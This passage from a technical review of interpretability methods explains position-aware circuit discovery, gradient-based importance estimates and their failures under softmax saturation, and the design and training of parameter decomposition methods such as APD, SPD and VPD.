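Circuit researchers have also had to deal with positions. A circuit is a small set of a model's parts, and connections between them, that is enough to perform a task. The parts are typically attention heads, MLPs or neurons, and the connections are called edges. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that automatic methods commonly sum an edge's scores over all positions, then include or exclude the edge at every position.

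Adding up an edge's scores across positions can misrank it in two ways. An edge that scores +5 at one position and −5 at another gets a total of 0, so the method may discard it even though it matters at both. An edge that scores 0.5 at each of 20 positions gets a total of 10, so it ranks above an edge that scores 6 at one position and 0 at the rest.

To see how much this matters, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". They compared a ranking that lets scores of opposite sign cancel across positions with one that doesn't. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when they kept the method the same and changed only the sample of sentences. A similar comparison for the second error, using the largest score at any position instead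 of the total, gave a difference of 17.5%, compared with 3.6% from changing the sample. The way of combining positions therefore affects which edges a researcher selects, but these comparisons can't determine which selection is correct.

Testing the circuits gives better evidence. Haklay and colleagues used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model has to complete with a later year. They used position-aware edge attribution patching to score each edge separately at each position. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits that don't distinguish between positions, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction follows directly from being able to drop an edge at the positions where it does nothing.

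All the prompts in that test have the same number of tokens, and each position has the same role in every prompt. Ordinary texts don't line up like this. If one sentence begins "The war lasted" and another "The Black Plague lasted", the third word is a verb in one and part of the subject in the other, so an average of the scores at position 3 would mix two roles. To avoid this, Haklay and colleagues divide each text into labelled spans, which they call a schema. "War" and "Black Plague" both become "Subject", and the method treats each span as one position. On two language models and three tasks, circuits built on schemas were smaller than equally faithful circuits without positions. But the method still adds the signed scores within a span, so a positive score at "Black" could cancel a negative one at "Plague".

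In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to count characters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because "v" appears eight times before the bar. The inputs vary in length, so the character after the bar can be anywhere from the 5th to the 29th symbol. Because a fixed position number would refer to different parts of different inputs, they name positions by role, such as "the target character" and "the colon".

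To find out which activations carried the count, they replaced them with activations from a second string that differed in a single character. The results suggested that the first layer's head collects the count at the target character and the second layer's head moves it to the colon. They then repeated the test with second strings that could differ in everything, including length, and found that the model's position signals also contributed noticeably. Longer strings tend to have higher counts, and the model had learned to use length as a rough clue. The first experiment could not have revealed this, because both strings in each pair had the same length.

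Parameter decomposition avoids part of the alignment problem. VPD assigns importance values to each text separately, and texts share only the subcomponents and the predictor, so the calculation doesn't assume that position 3 has the same role in two texts. The problem returns when we group subcomponents into larger mechanisms. VPD's grouping method looks for subcomponents that tend to be important at the same position, so it misses mechanisms spread over several positions, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. For example, 1.attn.q:308 matters at "is" and 1.attn.k:485 at "there", so the method has no direct way to detect that they work together.

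## How well do gradients estimate importance at each position?

Removing each subcomponent at each position, one at a time, would take about 20 million runs for the four-layer model on a full-length text. Gradients can estimate the effects of all 20 million removals from one ordinary run and one backward pass (the step in training that works out how the loss depends on every weight). The estimates are accurate when a removal changes the model only slightly, but they can be wrong by a factor of a thousand when the change is large.

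### The estimate at one position

Suppose a matrix W turns the vector x_t at position t into y_t = W x_t. Let L be the quantity we want to explain, such as the loss on the next token. The gradient δ_t = ∂L/∂y_t measures how fast L changes when each entry of y_t changes slightly. It covers every route from y_t to L, including those through later layers and later tokens.

Removing the subcomponent u vᵀ at position t changes y_t by −(v·x_t)u. If we treat L as a straight line near its current value, which is called a first-order estimate, the change in L is

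ΔL_t ≈ −(u·δ_t)(v·x_t).

The second factor is the reading v·x_t, and the first measures how sensitive L is to what the subcomponent writes. The estimate is therefore more informative than the subcomponent activation, which ignores everything downstream. To estimate the effect of removing the subcomponent everywhere, we add up the positions:

ΔL ≈ −Σ_t (u·δ_t)(v·x_t).

This sum splits exactly by position, even though the estimate itself is approximate, because a straight-line estimate has no terms for interactions between positions. Here is a case with two positions:

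| Position | Reading v·x_t | Sensitivity u·δ_t | Product | Estimated change in loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Both | | | 0 | 0 |

From the total alone, the subcomponent seems to do nothing, but it raises the loss at position 2 and lowers it at position 5. Training software normally computes only the gradient for the whole matrix, G = Σ_t δ_t x_tᵀ, so uᵀGv gives only the sum of the products. To get the separate terms, we have to keep x_t and δ_t for every position and compute each product before adding.

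Splitting by position doesn't prevent every cancellation. If L sums the losses on several predictions, δ_t sums their gradients, so a subcomponent that helps one later prediction and hurts another by the same amount can still score zero at position t.

We also can't use the KL divergence between the original and the ablated model as L for gradient estimates, although it is the usual measure of damage. It is zero at the original weights and can never be negative, so it has a minimum there and its gradient is zero. In the earlier example, lowering the probability of "blue" from 0.8 to 0.5 gave a divergence of 0.19, but the first-order estimate would be 0.

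### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

APD differentiates the model's outputs. Its components are much bigger than rank-one pieces, because each component P_c is a full set of weights with the same shape as the whole model. For a single output f_o, the first-order effect of P_c is

Σ_i (∂f_o/∂θ_i) P_c,i,

where i runs over all the weights θ in the model. If P_c is a single rank-one piece, this is the sum of products from the previous section, with f_o in place of L. APD runs one backward pass per output and combines the results into one attribution for each component on each input.

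Braun and colleagues use these attributions to choose which components to run during training. They train the components to sum to the model's weights. For each input, they also select the k components with the highest attributions, run the model with only the sum of those components as its weights, and adjust the components so that the output matches the original model's. A penalty also pushes each component's matrices towards low rank. In their experiments, k limits the total for a batch of inputs, so one input can use more components than another.

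APD was tested on small networks whose mechanisms were already known. In a toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, the learned components pointed in almost the same directions as the model's own weights (cosine similarity 0.998, where 1 means identical directions) but were about 11% too short. Training was brittle in this model and more reliable in one with 40 features in ten dimensions.

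A harder test used a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Each function is x + ReLU(x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. APD found a component for each function. The researchers then removed half of the components at random. The output barely changed if they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error was much larger if they removed any of those components. Some components partly computed a second function, and more did so when the researchers split the 50 neurons across two layers.

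All of these were static models, so the experiments don't show whether APD can choose the right components at each token position. Braun and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is only suitable for toy models. The reasons, which shaped later methods, include memory use. Splitting the four-layer model's 28 million weights into 38,912 full-size components would mean storing about a trillion numbers.

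Another problem is the choice of k. If a batch contains 20 active features but k allows 30 components, ten extra components have to take part, so training spreads some functions over several components. Braun and colleagues saw this in the 100-function network and think it explains much of why the components there were too small.

They also suspect that poor gradient attributions make the method less robust. SPD replaced the full-size components with rank-one pieces, and both the gradients and the choice of k with a learned importance predictor. VPD later brought gradients back, but to trace how subcomponents affect each other, with some of the gradient's paths blocked.

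### Decomposing the gradients themselves

Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), which Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) introduced three months after APD, also uses gradients but decomposes them instead of the weights. For each input, it picks another input at random and measures the divergence between the model's two outputs. The gradient of this divergence is usually nonzero because the outputs differ, and it shows which weight changes would move the first output towards or away from the second.

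L3D then finds a fixed set of directions in the space of weights, called subnetworks, so that any one gradient can be rebuilt from just a few of them. Suppose a model has three weights, and its gradients on three inputs are (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 5) and (−1, −1, 0). The directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) can rebuild all three, and each gradient needs only one of them. L3D learns two matrices to do this. The first converts each gradient into a score per subnetwork. L3D keeps the largest scores, and the second matrix converts them back into a gradient.

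In a toy network trained to compute weighted sums of ten inputs, L3D found one subnetwork per input, with a reconstruction error of 6.4%. The researchers could also read the weights of the sums from the subnetworks fairly accurately (r² = 0.92). They then split one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories into 100 subnetworks. The error was 40%, and they describe the results as mainly qualitative. In one of their selected examples, a subnetwork affects the prediction of "you" after "Thank".

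L3D can show which predictions depend on a subnetwork, but not where in the text its weights mattered, because the gradient for a weight matrix sums over every position, as in the table above. L3D also doesn't require the subnetworks to sum to the original weights, so it has no direct equivalent of removing one. Chrisman and colleagues instead shift the weights slightly along a subnetwork's direction and see which outputs change. In a toy network that squares its inputs, small shifts affected mostly the relevant output. Larger shifts began to affect the others too, though much less. They write that it is an open question whether local gradients work for every circuit in a real model.

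*Beyond Patching* (2026) also decomposes gradients, but takes them from paraphrases of the same prompt. Singular value decomposition separates the directions the paraphrases share from those that vary with the wording. The shared directions should describe the task rather than a particular sentence. This addresses a weakness of gradients taken on a single text, which reflect incidental details of that text.

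### Attribution patching with positions

Circuit researchers arrived at nearly the same estimate by working with activations. Overwriting a component's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt is what *CircuitKIT* (2026) calls activation patching, and each patch needs its own run. Neel Nanda's attribution patching estimates the effect of all the patches together:

ΔM ≈ (z* − z)·∂M/∂z.

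Here z is the activation on the first prompt, z* is its value on the second, and M is a measure such as the difference between two logits. If z is a subcomponent's contribution u(v·x_t) and we set z* to zero, the formula becomes −(u·δ_t)(v·x_t), with M in place of L.

In 2023, Syed, Rager and Conmy extended the idea to edges by multiplying the change in the sending part's output by the gradient at the receiving part's input. Haklay and colleagues note that this method, edge attribution patching, found better circuits than an earlier greedy search that used real patches. That doesn't mean gradients are more accurate than patches, since a greedy search can choose badly even when every measurement is exact.

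The edge formula assumes that both ends of an edge are at the same position, but attention connects different positions. Position-aware edge attribution patching therefore treats the query at t, and the key and value at each position up to t, as separate inputs to the head at t. To score the key edge from "sky" to "is", for example, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Replace the key at "sky" with its value from the contrasting prompt.
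2. Recompute the head's attention and its output at "is".
3. Multiply the change in that output by the gradient of M at "is".

The method computes the head's own softmax exactly and uses a linear approximation only in the last step, for what happens after the softmax.

Haklay and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. They gave the year-completion prompts only to GPT-2 small, and the "Mary and John" sentences to both GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B. The third task, Winobias, measures gender bias in how Llama 3 8B matches a pronoun to one of two professions. For each task, they used 500 examples to find a circuit and another 500 to test it. The test measures how often the circuit predicts the same final token as the full model after they ablate every edge outside the circuit. On this test, circuits built on schemas matched larger circuits without positions.

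The results also depended on how the text was divided into spans. Another language model, prompted to write a schema for the year prompts, put all four digits of the starting year in one span, and the smaller circuits agreed less often with the full model. When it was also given the tokens that had large gradients in GPT-2, it separated the century from the last two digits, as a human-written schema did, and the circuits were about as faithful as those from the human schema. Labelling positions by their meaning in the sentence is therefore not always enough, because a model may treat parts of a single unit differently.

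### When the softmax saturates

Gradients are least reliable when a small change to the model has a very different effect from a large one. For example, suppose an attention head can attend to two tokens, A and B, and the score for A is higher by s. The softmax gives A a share of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A component contributes part of this gap, and we want to know how far A's share falls if we remove that component.

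| Score gap s | Amount due to the component | Estimated fall in A's share | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the softmax is saturated. A already receives 99.995% of the attention, so a small change to the gap barely affects A's share, and the gradient is close to zero. But removing the component entirely eliminates the gap and reduces A's share to 50%. The gradient underestimates this effect by a factor of about 1,100. A method that keeps only the components with the largest gradients would probably discard the one component that concentrates the head's attention on A.

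The estimate can also be too high. In the third row, the other components contribute −10, which exactly cancels this component's contribution. The softmax is steepest at a gap of zero, so the estimate is 2.5, even though A's share is only 0.5 to begin with.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points as we scale the component from 0 to its full size. For the second row, averaging at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its size gives an estimate of 0.499, almost exactly right. This takes five backward passes instead of one. Repeating it separately for millions of subcomponents would take too much compute, but we can scale them all together instead.

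However, scaling components together changes what we measure. Suppose two components each add 10 to a gap of 20. Removing either one alone has almost no effect, as with the redundant pair discussed earlier, and leaves A with 99.995% of the attention. Removing both reduces it to 50%. The ordinary gradient is also close to zero for each component. If we scale both together, integrated gradients give each a score of 0.25, which is half of the total fall and matches its Shapley value.

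Another remedy is to use gradients only to decide which contributions to test first. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) ranks the contributions to an attention score by integrated gradients and removes them in that order. It recalculates the attention share exactly after each removal and stops once the share falls below a threshold. Poor gradient estimates can lead to removing more contributions than necessary, but they don't affect the accuracy of the recalculated share. The ranking is not updated between removals, so it may be out of date after the first few.

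AtP*, a variant of attribution patching that Kramár and colleagues published in 2024, recalculates the softmax whenever it changes a query or key. Position-aware edge attribution patching does the same. This solves the problem inside the patched head, but both methods still use gradients for everything after it, so they can miss the patch's effect on a saturated head in a later layer.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) compares gradient scores with the effect of changing each input to a transformer by one standard deviation. The two were highly correlated, more so on linear data than on nonlinear data. This is encouraging for using gradients to rank inputs, but the experiment changed inputs by a moderate amount and did not remove any weights. Gradient scores can also contain a few very large errors despite a high overall correlation, and a saturated head could cause one.

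### Assigning credit without gradients

The Unpack method in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) runs the model once, fixes the attention shares and neuron outputs at their values from that run, and traces a prediction backwards by arithmetic. It uses no gradients or interventions.

Unpack relies on the residual stream being a sum, so the score for the predicted token is approximately a sum of contributions from the embedding, the heads and the MLPs. Each contribution becomes that component's credit. Unpack divides a head's credit among the positions it attended to, according to how much each added to the head's output, and divides an MLP's credit among its neurons in a similar way. It then passes each share back to the earlier components that produced the inputs, and repeats this until all the credit has reached the input tokens.

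At each attention head, Unpack passes a third of the credit through the query, which keeps it at the current position, and two thirds through the key and value to the position the head attended to. The same head can therefore receive different amounts of credit at different positions. Unpack also scores some rank-one parts of the weights by crediting single neurons, but it doesn't search for better ways to split a matrix.

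Because Unpack divides scores in proportion, saturation doesn't make the credit disappear. A component that supplies a key's entire score gets all the credit for that key, however flat the softmax is. But proportional shares become very large when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of +5 and −4 total 1, so their shares would be 500% and −400%. To limit this, Unpack divides by at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, here 7.2, which gives 69% and −56%. Without such a minimum, the method ranked input tokens no better than chance. Any factor from 0.2 upwards worked about equally well.

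Chen and colleagues first compared the connections in their graph with ablations. They scored each component by how strongly it feeds into later heads or MLPs, then removed its output from their inputs and measured the damage to the model's predictions. In five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between score and damage within a layer ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. This supports Unpack's way of measuring connections, but it doesn't test whether the credit is right at a particular token, because each score sums over all positions.

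Unpack also traced the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had used patching to find which heads feed into which others. Starting from one head in the known circuit, Unpack ranked the earlier heads that contribute to it. The expected kind of head appeared in at least 95% of cases and typically ranked third or better. But this ranking excludes first-layer heads, which would otherwise take many of the top places.

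These first-layer heads receive a lot of credit whether or not the model is doing the task. Chen and colleagues found this by running similar prompts with no repeated name for the model to detect. On these prompts, the known circuit's heads in layers 2 to 6 (counting from 0) appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the first-layer heads appeared about as often as before. They compare the first-layer heads to a constant that the model adds on every input.

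The way Unpack divides credit could be part of the reason. If a component adds 10 to the attention score of every token, removing that contribution would leave the attention unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Unpack still gives the component credit in proportion to the 10 points it adds.

Chen and colleagues accept that a large contribution doesn't show that a component is causally necessary. To tell the two apart, they needed a matching set of prompts without the task, which they didn't have for year completion. They suggest using Unpack to find routes through the model that look important, then testing those routes with interventions.

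## How is a network trained to predict importance at each position?

In SPD and VPD, researchers train the importance predictor together with the subcomponents. At every training step, they ablate the model according to the predictions and check how the output changes. The predictor therefore learns from real ablations, whereas a gradient only describes the effect of small changes.

Measuring importance directly would take far too many runs. VPD trains on 64 texts at a time, so at 20 million runs per text, a single training step would need about 1.3 billion runs. At 10,000 runs a second, that would take 35 hours, and we would have to repeat it for each of VPD's 400,000 training steps because the subcomponents change after each one.

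Even all those runs wouldn't give us the importance values, because the strict criterion covers every combination of removals. With 20 million masks, there are 2 to the power of 20 million all-or-nothing combinations.

Another option is to search for one text's importance values directly, lowering them step by step for as long as the ablated model still gives the right output. Bushnaq and colleagues do this in the VPD report when they study a single prediction. But VPD's training goes through 25.6 million texts, and a separate search for each would be slow. A predictor generalizes from one text to similar ones, and once trained, it gives all 20 million values for a new text in a single run.

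### One training step

A training step in SPD works as follows:

1. Run the original model on a batch of inputs, and store its outputs and the vector entering each weight matrix.
2. Use these vectors to predict an importance g for every subcomponent on every input.
3. Draw a random number r between 0 and 1 for each one, and compute its mask, m = g + (1 − g)r.
4. Run the model again with the masked subcomponents in place of the original matrices.
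5. Measure how far the two outputs differ, then add a penalty for large importance values and another for any gap between the subcomponents' sum and the original weights.
6. Use the gradient of this total to adjust both the subcomponents and the predictor. The original model never changes.

SPD also repeats steps 4 and 5 with only one matrix masked at a time. One random draw per step is enough, according to Bushnaq and colleagues.

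We can work out where this process settles in a simple case. Suppose a subcomponent adds c to the output, and we measure the difference between outputs by its square. A mask of m leaves an error of c(1 − m), which equals c(1 − g)(1 − r). Averaged over all values of r, the squared error is c²(1 − g)²/3. If the penalty is 0.01 × g, the total is lowest at

g = 1 − 0.015/c²,

or at 0 if c is below about 0.12. A contribution of 1 gets an importance of 0.985, a contribution of 0.2 gets 0.625, and a contribution of 0.1 gets 0. A larger penalty would raise the threshold of 0.12.

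To train the network, we need to know how the loss changes with g, but we can't differentiate a random draw. SPD therefore draws r separately, then computes the mask from g and r with a differentiable formula. This is known as the reparametrisation trick. If r is 0.5, for example, raising g by 0.1 raises the mask by 0.05.

Random masks also help correct mistakes in the predicted importances. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 gets a mask of r, so it usually still takes part in the ablated run. If the output depends on it, the gradient can raise its importance. In APD, a component outside the top k took no part in the run, so it got no such signal. Bushnaq and colleagues think this is one reason why SPD is less sensitive to its settings.

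### Results on toy models

SPD recovered the expected mechanisms in the toy models that researchers had used to test APD. In the network that stores five features in two dimensions, the subcomponents matched the model's weights in direction (cosine similarity 1.000) and were within 1% of their length, whereas APD's components were too short.

Bushnaq and colleagues then made this network harder to decompose by inserting an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged. A 2×2 identity matrix has rank 2, so two subcomponents are enough however many features pass through it. SPD used two of its 20 available subcomponents, whereas APD failed on this model.

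In the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, SPD split the first matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function. It split the second matrix into 50 subcomponents that were important together on almost every input, which suggests that this matrix is a single part of rank 50. APD had divided the second matrix into about 100 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues now consider that result wrong and attribute it to a poor choice of k. SPD gave similar results when the neurons were spread over two or three layers, although the outcome depended partly on the random starting values.

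These networks are all static models, and a very simple predictor was enough for them. They also exposed a fault in how SPD turned the predictor's output into a number between 0 and 1.

### Why negative importances caused trouble

A neural network's raw output can be any number. The usual way to map it to the range from 0 to 1 is a sigmoid, which approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them. SPD needs exact zeros and ones, so it starts from a hard sigmoid, which turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1.

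The hard sigmoid is flat outside this range, so training can get stuck. Suppose the raw output is −2 for a subcomponent that matters. Raising it to −1.9 would leave the importance at 0, so the gradient is zero and the mistake persists. Leaky hard sigmoids solve this with a slope of 0.01 where the curve would otherwise be flat. SPD uses one version to compute the masks and another to compute the penalty:

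| Raw output | Hard sigmoid | Leaky below 0 (for masks) | Leaky above 1 (for the penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |

The loss that compares the outputs tends to raise importances, so the function that produces the masks needs a nonzero slope for inputs below 0, where an importance may be too low. The penalty lowers importances, so its function needs a nonzero slope for inputs above 1.

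However, the masks can now be slightly negative, which reverses a subcomponent's contribution. Bushnaq and colleagues originally thought this was harmless because, if a subcomponent doesn't affect the output, scaling it below zero usually shouldn't either.

The harm showed up in the network with 100 functions. With the penalty on importance set too high, SPD split the second matrix into about 100 subcomponents instead of 50, roughly one per function. This looked like feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder breaks one feature into finer ones as it gets more units. Parameter decomposition is supposed to avoid this because the pieces have to sum to the original weights. In the VPD report, Bushnaq and colleagues write that the splitting largely disappears once masks can't be negative. In their post about the report, they attribute the splitting to a "math bug".

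One possible reason is that negative importances changed the masks without increasing the penalty. An importance of 0 gives masks that average 0.5, while an importance of −0.2 gives masks between −0.2 and 1, which average 0.4. The penalty counts both importances as 0. The predictor could therefore shrink the average contribution of subcomponents that didn't belong in the answer, which would weaken the pressure in training to remove them.

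VPD uses the plain hard sigmoid whenever it runs the model, so no mask is negative. When it calculates gradients, it uses a slope of 0.01 for raw outputs below 0, a technique called a straight-through estimator. It does this only for changes that would raise the importance. Otherwise, training could keep pushing a raw output further below 0, even though the importance was already 0.

### Three designs for the predictor

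SPD gives every subcomponent its own small MLP, whose input is a single number, the reading v·x. In most of the experiments the hidden layer has 16 neurons, giving 49 parameters per subcomponent. The hidden layer lets the MLP represent more than a simple threshold, so a subcomponent could be important at readings of 4 and −4 but unimportant near 0.

Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer in front of the MLPs, so that the importance at one position can depend on the others. With σ for the leaky hard sigmoid and γ_c for the MLP of subcomponent c, their predictor computes

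g(t, c) = σ(γ_c(x̄_t)), where x̄_t = [softmax((q_t Kᵀ + b_t)/√d) V, x_t].

Here x_t is the vector entering the matrix at position t, and q_t is a query computed from it. K and V contain a key and a value for every position in the text, and d is the length of a key. The term b_t adjusts the attention scores according to the distance between positions. The softmax term is a weighted average of the values, and the predictor concatenates this average with x_t before passing both to the MLP. The values and the x_t passed to the MLP also carry a learned signal for their position in the text.

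The equation doesn't mask later tokens, so the predictor can use them to give two copies of "bank" different importances. The attention layer made training slower, especially on long texts. At 64 tokens, the toy decomposition described below ran at 10 steps a second with the attention layer and 12 with SPD's design. At 1,024 tokens, the speeds were 6 and 9, and the attention version ran at only 2 without an efficient implementation of attention.

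This predictor still bases its values for a matrix only on the vectors entering that matrix. Whether a subcomponent in layer 1 matters can depend on what layer 3 does with its contribution, and the predictor would have to infer this without information from layer 3. Bushnaq and colleagues had already suggested in the SPD paper that a predictor might need information from later layers.

VPD computes importances for the whole model with a single transformer, which receives activations from every layer. At each position, it takes the input vector of each of the 24 matrices, rescales each vector to a standard size and joins them into a list of 27,648 numbers. A linear map reduces the list to 2,048 numbers, which then pass through eight transformer layers that attend to both earlier and later positions. A final linear map produces 38,912 numbers per position, one for each subcomponent, and the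 hard sigmoid turns them into importances.

| | SPD | Attention layer plus MLPs | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | One MLP per subcomponent | One attention layer per matrix, one MLP per subcomponent | One transformer for the whole model |
| Input at the position | The subcomponent's own reading | The vector entering the matrix | The vectors entering all 24 matrices |
| Uses other positions | No | Yes | Yes |
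| Uses other layers | No | No | Yes |

Bushnaq and colleagues still consider VPD's predictor relatively simple for a task that involves every subcomponent at every position, and suspect a more sophisticated design would be more accurate.

### A test with a known answer

Christensen and Smith tested their predictor on the toy transformer that has to output m, the token after the first s. This behaviour is called induction, and the head that looks up the earlier token is an induction head. Each input has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128, and the model's vectors have 16 entries. Christensen and Smith started with 100 subcomponents for each of the six query, key and value matrices and trained the decomposition for 100,000 steps.

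The active subcomponents appeared almost exactly where the two-step account of the task predicts. Across all positions and inputs, the decomposition used 16 of 600 subcomponents, with 11 for the second layer's value matrix and one for each of the other five matrices. Christensen and Smith also pruned the model with singular value decomposition, repeatedly removing whichever piece did the least damage. SPD needed fewer pieces than this method to match the original output.

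The first layer's query matrix is the best evidence that the predictor's attention layer is useful. Any ordinary token can be m, and the same token can appear elsewhere in the text. The vector that enters the first layer at m contains nothing about the token before it. A predictor that received only this vector couldn't tell that an s came before m, so it would have to mark the query subcomponent as active at many other tokens too. The attention predictor marked it as active at m every time and at only about 0.1% of the unrelated tokens. Christensen and Smith compare the speed of the simpler designs on this task, but not the decompositions they produce.

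In a separate experiment, the researchers tested how the first layer finds the s before m. When they removed the position signal from m before applying the query matrix, the attention from m to the first s fell from 1.0 to 0.094, even though the key at s still had its own position signal. The head therefore relies on position to find the previous token. Christensen and Smith conclude that the key matrix aligns each token with the position signal of the next one.

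The reported losses are low. The subcomponents sum to the original weights with a mean squared error of 3 × 10⁻⁹. When the masks equal the importance values, the KL divergence between the original and ablated outputs is 10⁻⁴, whether the researchers replace all the matrices together or one layer's matrix at a time.

### The mismatch in the first layer's attention

The ablated model doesn't reproduce everything inside the original. The two models' attention is almost the same in the second layer, with a KL divergence of 0.002, but differs more in the first, where the divergence is 0.385. A head would have about that divergence if it gave one token all its attention before the ablation and 68% afterwards.

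This is probably because Christensen and Smith scored only the prediction at the last token. The first layer's attention affects that prediction through m, which has to attend to the first s. At other positions, the predictor can give the query subcomponent an importance of 0, because ablating it there makes the attention uniform and no loss term penalises that.

The mismatch comes from the ablations, and probably from positions that don't affect the answer. The subcomponents sum to the original weights, so setting every mask to 1 would restore the original attention. If 0.385 is an average over all 64 positions and the entire mismatch is at m, the divergence there would be about 25, and m would almost stop attending to the first s. The model would then lose the information it needs, but its final output hardly changed. Measuring the divergence at m separately would show how much of the mismatch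 is there.

The low output loss still doesn't show that the decomposition describes the first head in general. If the original head attends to the previous token throughout the text, the decomposition would make this behaviour appear to happen only after an s. This does little harm in the toy model, which has no other task that the attention could serve. In a language model, the same head may help with predictions throughout the text, which a decomposition scored only on the last token would miss.

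This is also the only test in which Christensen and Smith used the attention predictor. When they decomposed GPT-2 small, they used a version that reads only the vector at the current position.

### How large is VPD's predictor?

Bushnaq and colleagues give the dimensions of VPD's predictor, so we can calculate its size. An ordinary attention layer has four matrices and an MLP has two.

| Part of the predictor | Calculation | Parameters |
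|---|---|---|
| Input map | 27,648 × 2,048 | 56.6 million |
| Attention, 8 layers | 8 × 4 × 2,048 × 2,048 | 134.2 million |
| MLPs, 8 layers | 8 × 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 268.4 million |
| Output map | 2,048 × 38,912 | 79.7 million |
| Total | | 539 million |

The predictor is eight times as large as the four-layer language model and 19 times as large as the part that VPD decomposes. The model has about 67 million parameters, including the embedding, which VPD does not decompose, and VPD decomposes 28 million of them. The subcomponents contain about 121 million numbers, because there are more subcomponents than an exact split of the matrices would need.

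A shallower predictor would still be large. Bushnaq and colleagues usually make the predictor between half and twice as deep as the model, though they say they haven't investigated this choice much. Here that range runs from two layers to the eight they used. A two-layer predictor of the same width would have about 237 million parameters, still more than eight times the number of decomposed weights. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger language models to need larger predictors.

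The predictor was even larger relative to the toy induction model. If that model's six matrices are 16 × 16, as its vector size suggests, they contain 1,536 weights. The predictor had 600 MLPs with 545 parameters each, or about 327,000 parameters, more than 200 times as many.

### Could the predictor do the model's work?

The predictor has 539 million parameters, so it could in principle carry out much of the language model's computation itself. It also has the information to do so, because it receives activations from the last layer, where the model has almost finished computing its answer. If it did, the decomposition might appear to reproduce the model when the predictor was computing much of the answer.

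A reader raised a similar worry in a discussion of *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, pointing out that circuit researchers had already seen learned masks yield mechanisms that didn't match the model's own. The method's developers replied that their definition of an inactive component is strict enough that the function that picks the masks can be arbitrarily flexible.

Suppose a model should output 3 on one text and 7 on another, and we replace it with a single component that always writes 10. If the predictor's values were used directly as masks, the predictor could output 0.3 for the first text and 0.7 for the second, and both answers would be right. The predictor would have supplied those answers, because the component contains nothing about either text.

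In SPD and VPD, an importance of 0.3 is only the mask's minimum. The mask can take any value from 0.3 to 1, so the component's output can be anywhere from 3 to 10, and comparison with the original model reveals the mistake. The output is stable only if the component's importance is 1, in which case it writes 10 on both texts.

Sparse autoencoders lack this protection because the encoder's outputs directly scale the features, so a powerful encoder could compute something that the model doesn't represent. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that their method should therefore work with any kind of predictor, while there is reason to keep the encoders simple in dictionary learning methods such as sparse autoencoders.

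Experience with VPD supports the argument. Bushnaq and colleagues report that training with masks equal to the importance values would make almost perfect reconstruction trivial, without the decomposition capturing any more of the model's computation, so they use such masks only for evaluation. Christensen and Smith did train with them, alongside random masks. Their output divergence of 10⁻⁴ also comes from masks equal to the importance values, so it is weaker evidence than an equally low divergence under random masks would be. The match between active subcomponents and the expected positions is more convincing.

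The protection is still incomplete because the predictor chooses which subcomponents to protect on each text. Earlier, we split a weight of 5 into P = 5, Q = 5 and R = −5, and declared P important for one input and Q for another. Under random masks, protecting only P gives an output of 5 + 5r − 5r′ on the input 1, which can be anywhere between 0 and 10. Training would soon penalise that error. But with thousands of small pieces that cancel, the random errors would mostly average out and only an unlucky combination of masks would reveal the problem, so VPD deliberately searches for such combinations.

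A weak predictor can also distort the decomposition. The penalty applies to predicted importance, so if the predictor can't distinguish a text where a subcomponent matters from one where it doesn't, it has to assign high importance on both and incurs the penalty on both. Training can reduce the penalty by changing the subcomponents until their importance is easier to predict, so a small predictor is not necessarily the safer choice.

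A large predictor instead leaves the explanation incomplete, because the rule it uses to choose important subcomponents is spread over 539 million parameters. We can check its list for a given text by running ablations, but Bushnaq and colleagues still had to compare example texts to find out why 1.attn.q:308 matters on some copula verbs and not on others.

The predictor may also be wrong about texts unlike those in its training data. For a single text, researchers can search directly for importance values instead of using the predictor's, but the search still uses the subcomponents that the predictor helped shape during training.

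## Which training objectives keep the components faithful to the model?

A decomposition can reproduce all of a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model computes them. SPD and VPD try to prevent this by training on several losses at once. VPD's total loss is

L = 10⁷ L_Δ + 0.5 L_stochastic + 0.5 L_adversarial + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency.

L_Δ measures the gap between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. L_stochastic compares the original model's output with that of the model ablated using random masks, and L_adversarial makes the same comparison using masks chosen to do damage. L_importance and L_frequency keep the importance values low.

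### Making the subcomponents sum to the weights

Without a constraint on the sum, training could produce a different network that happens to give the same outputs. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 2 in one layer and by 3 in the next. Pieces that multiply by 1 and then by 6 would give the same output, but they would describe weights the model doesn't have. SPD therefore penalises the squared gap between each matrix and the sum of its subcomponents:

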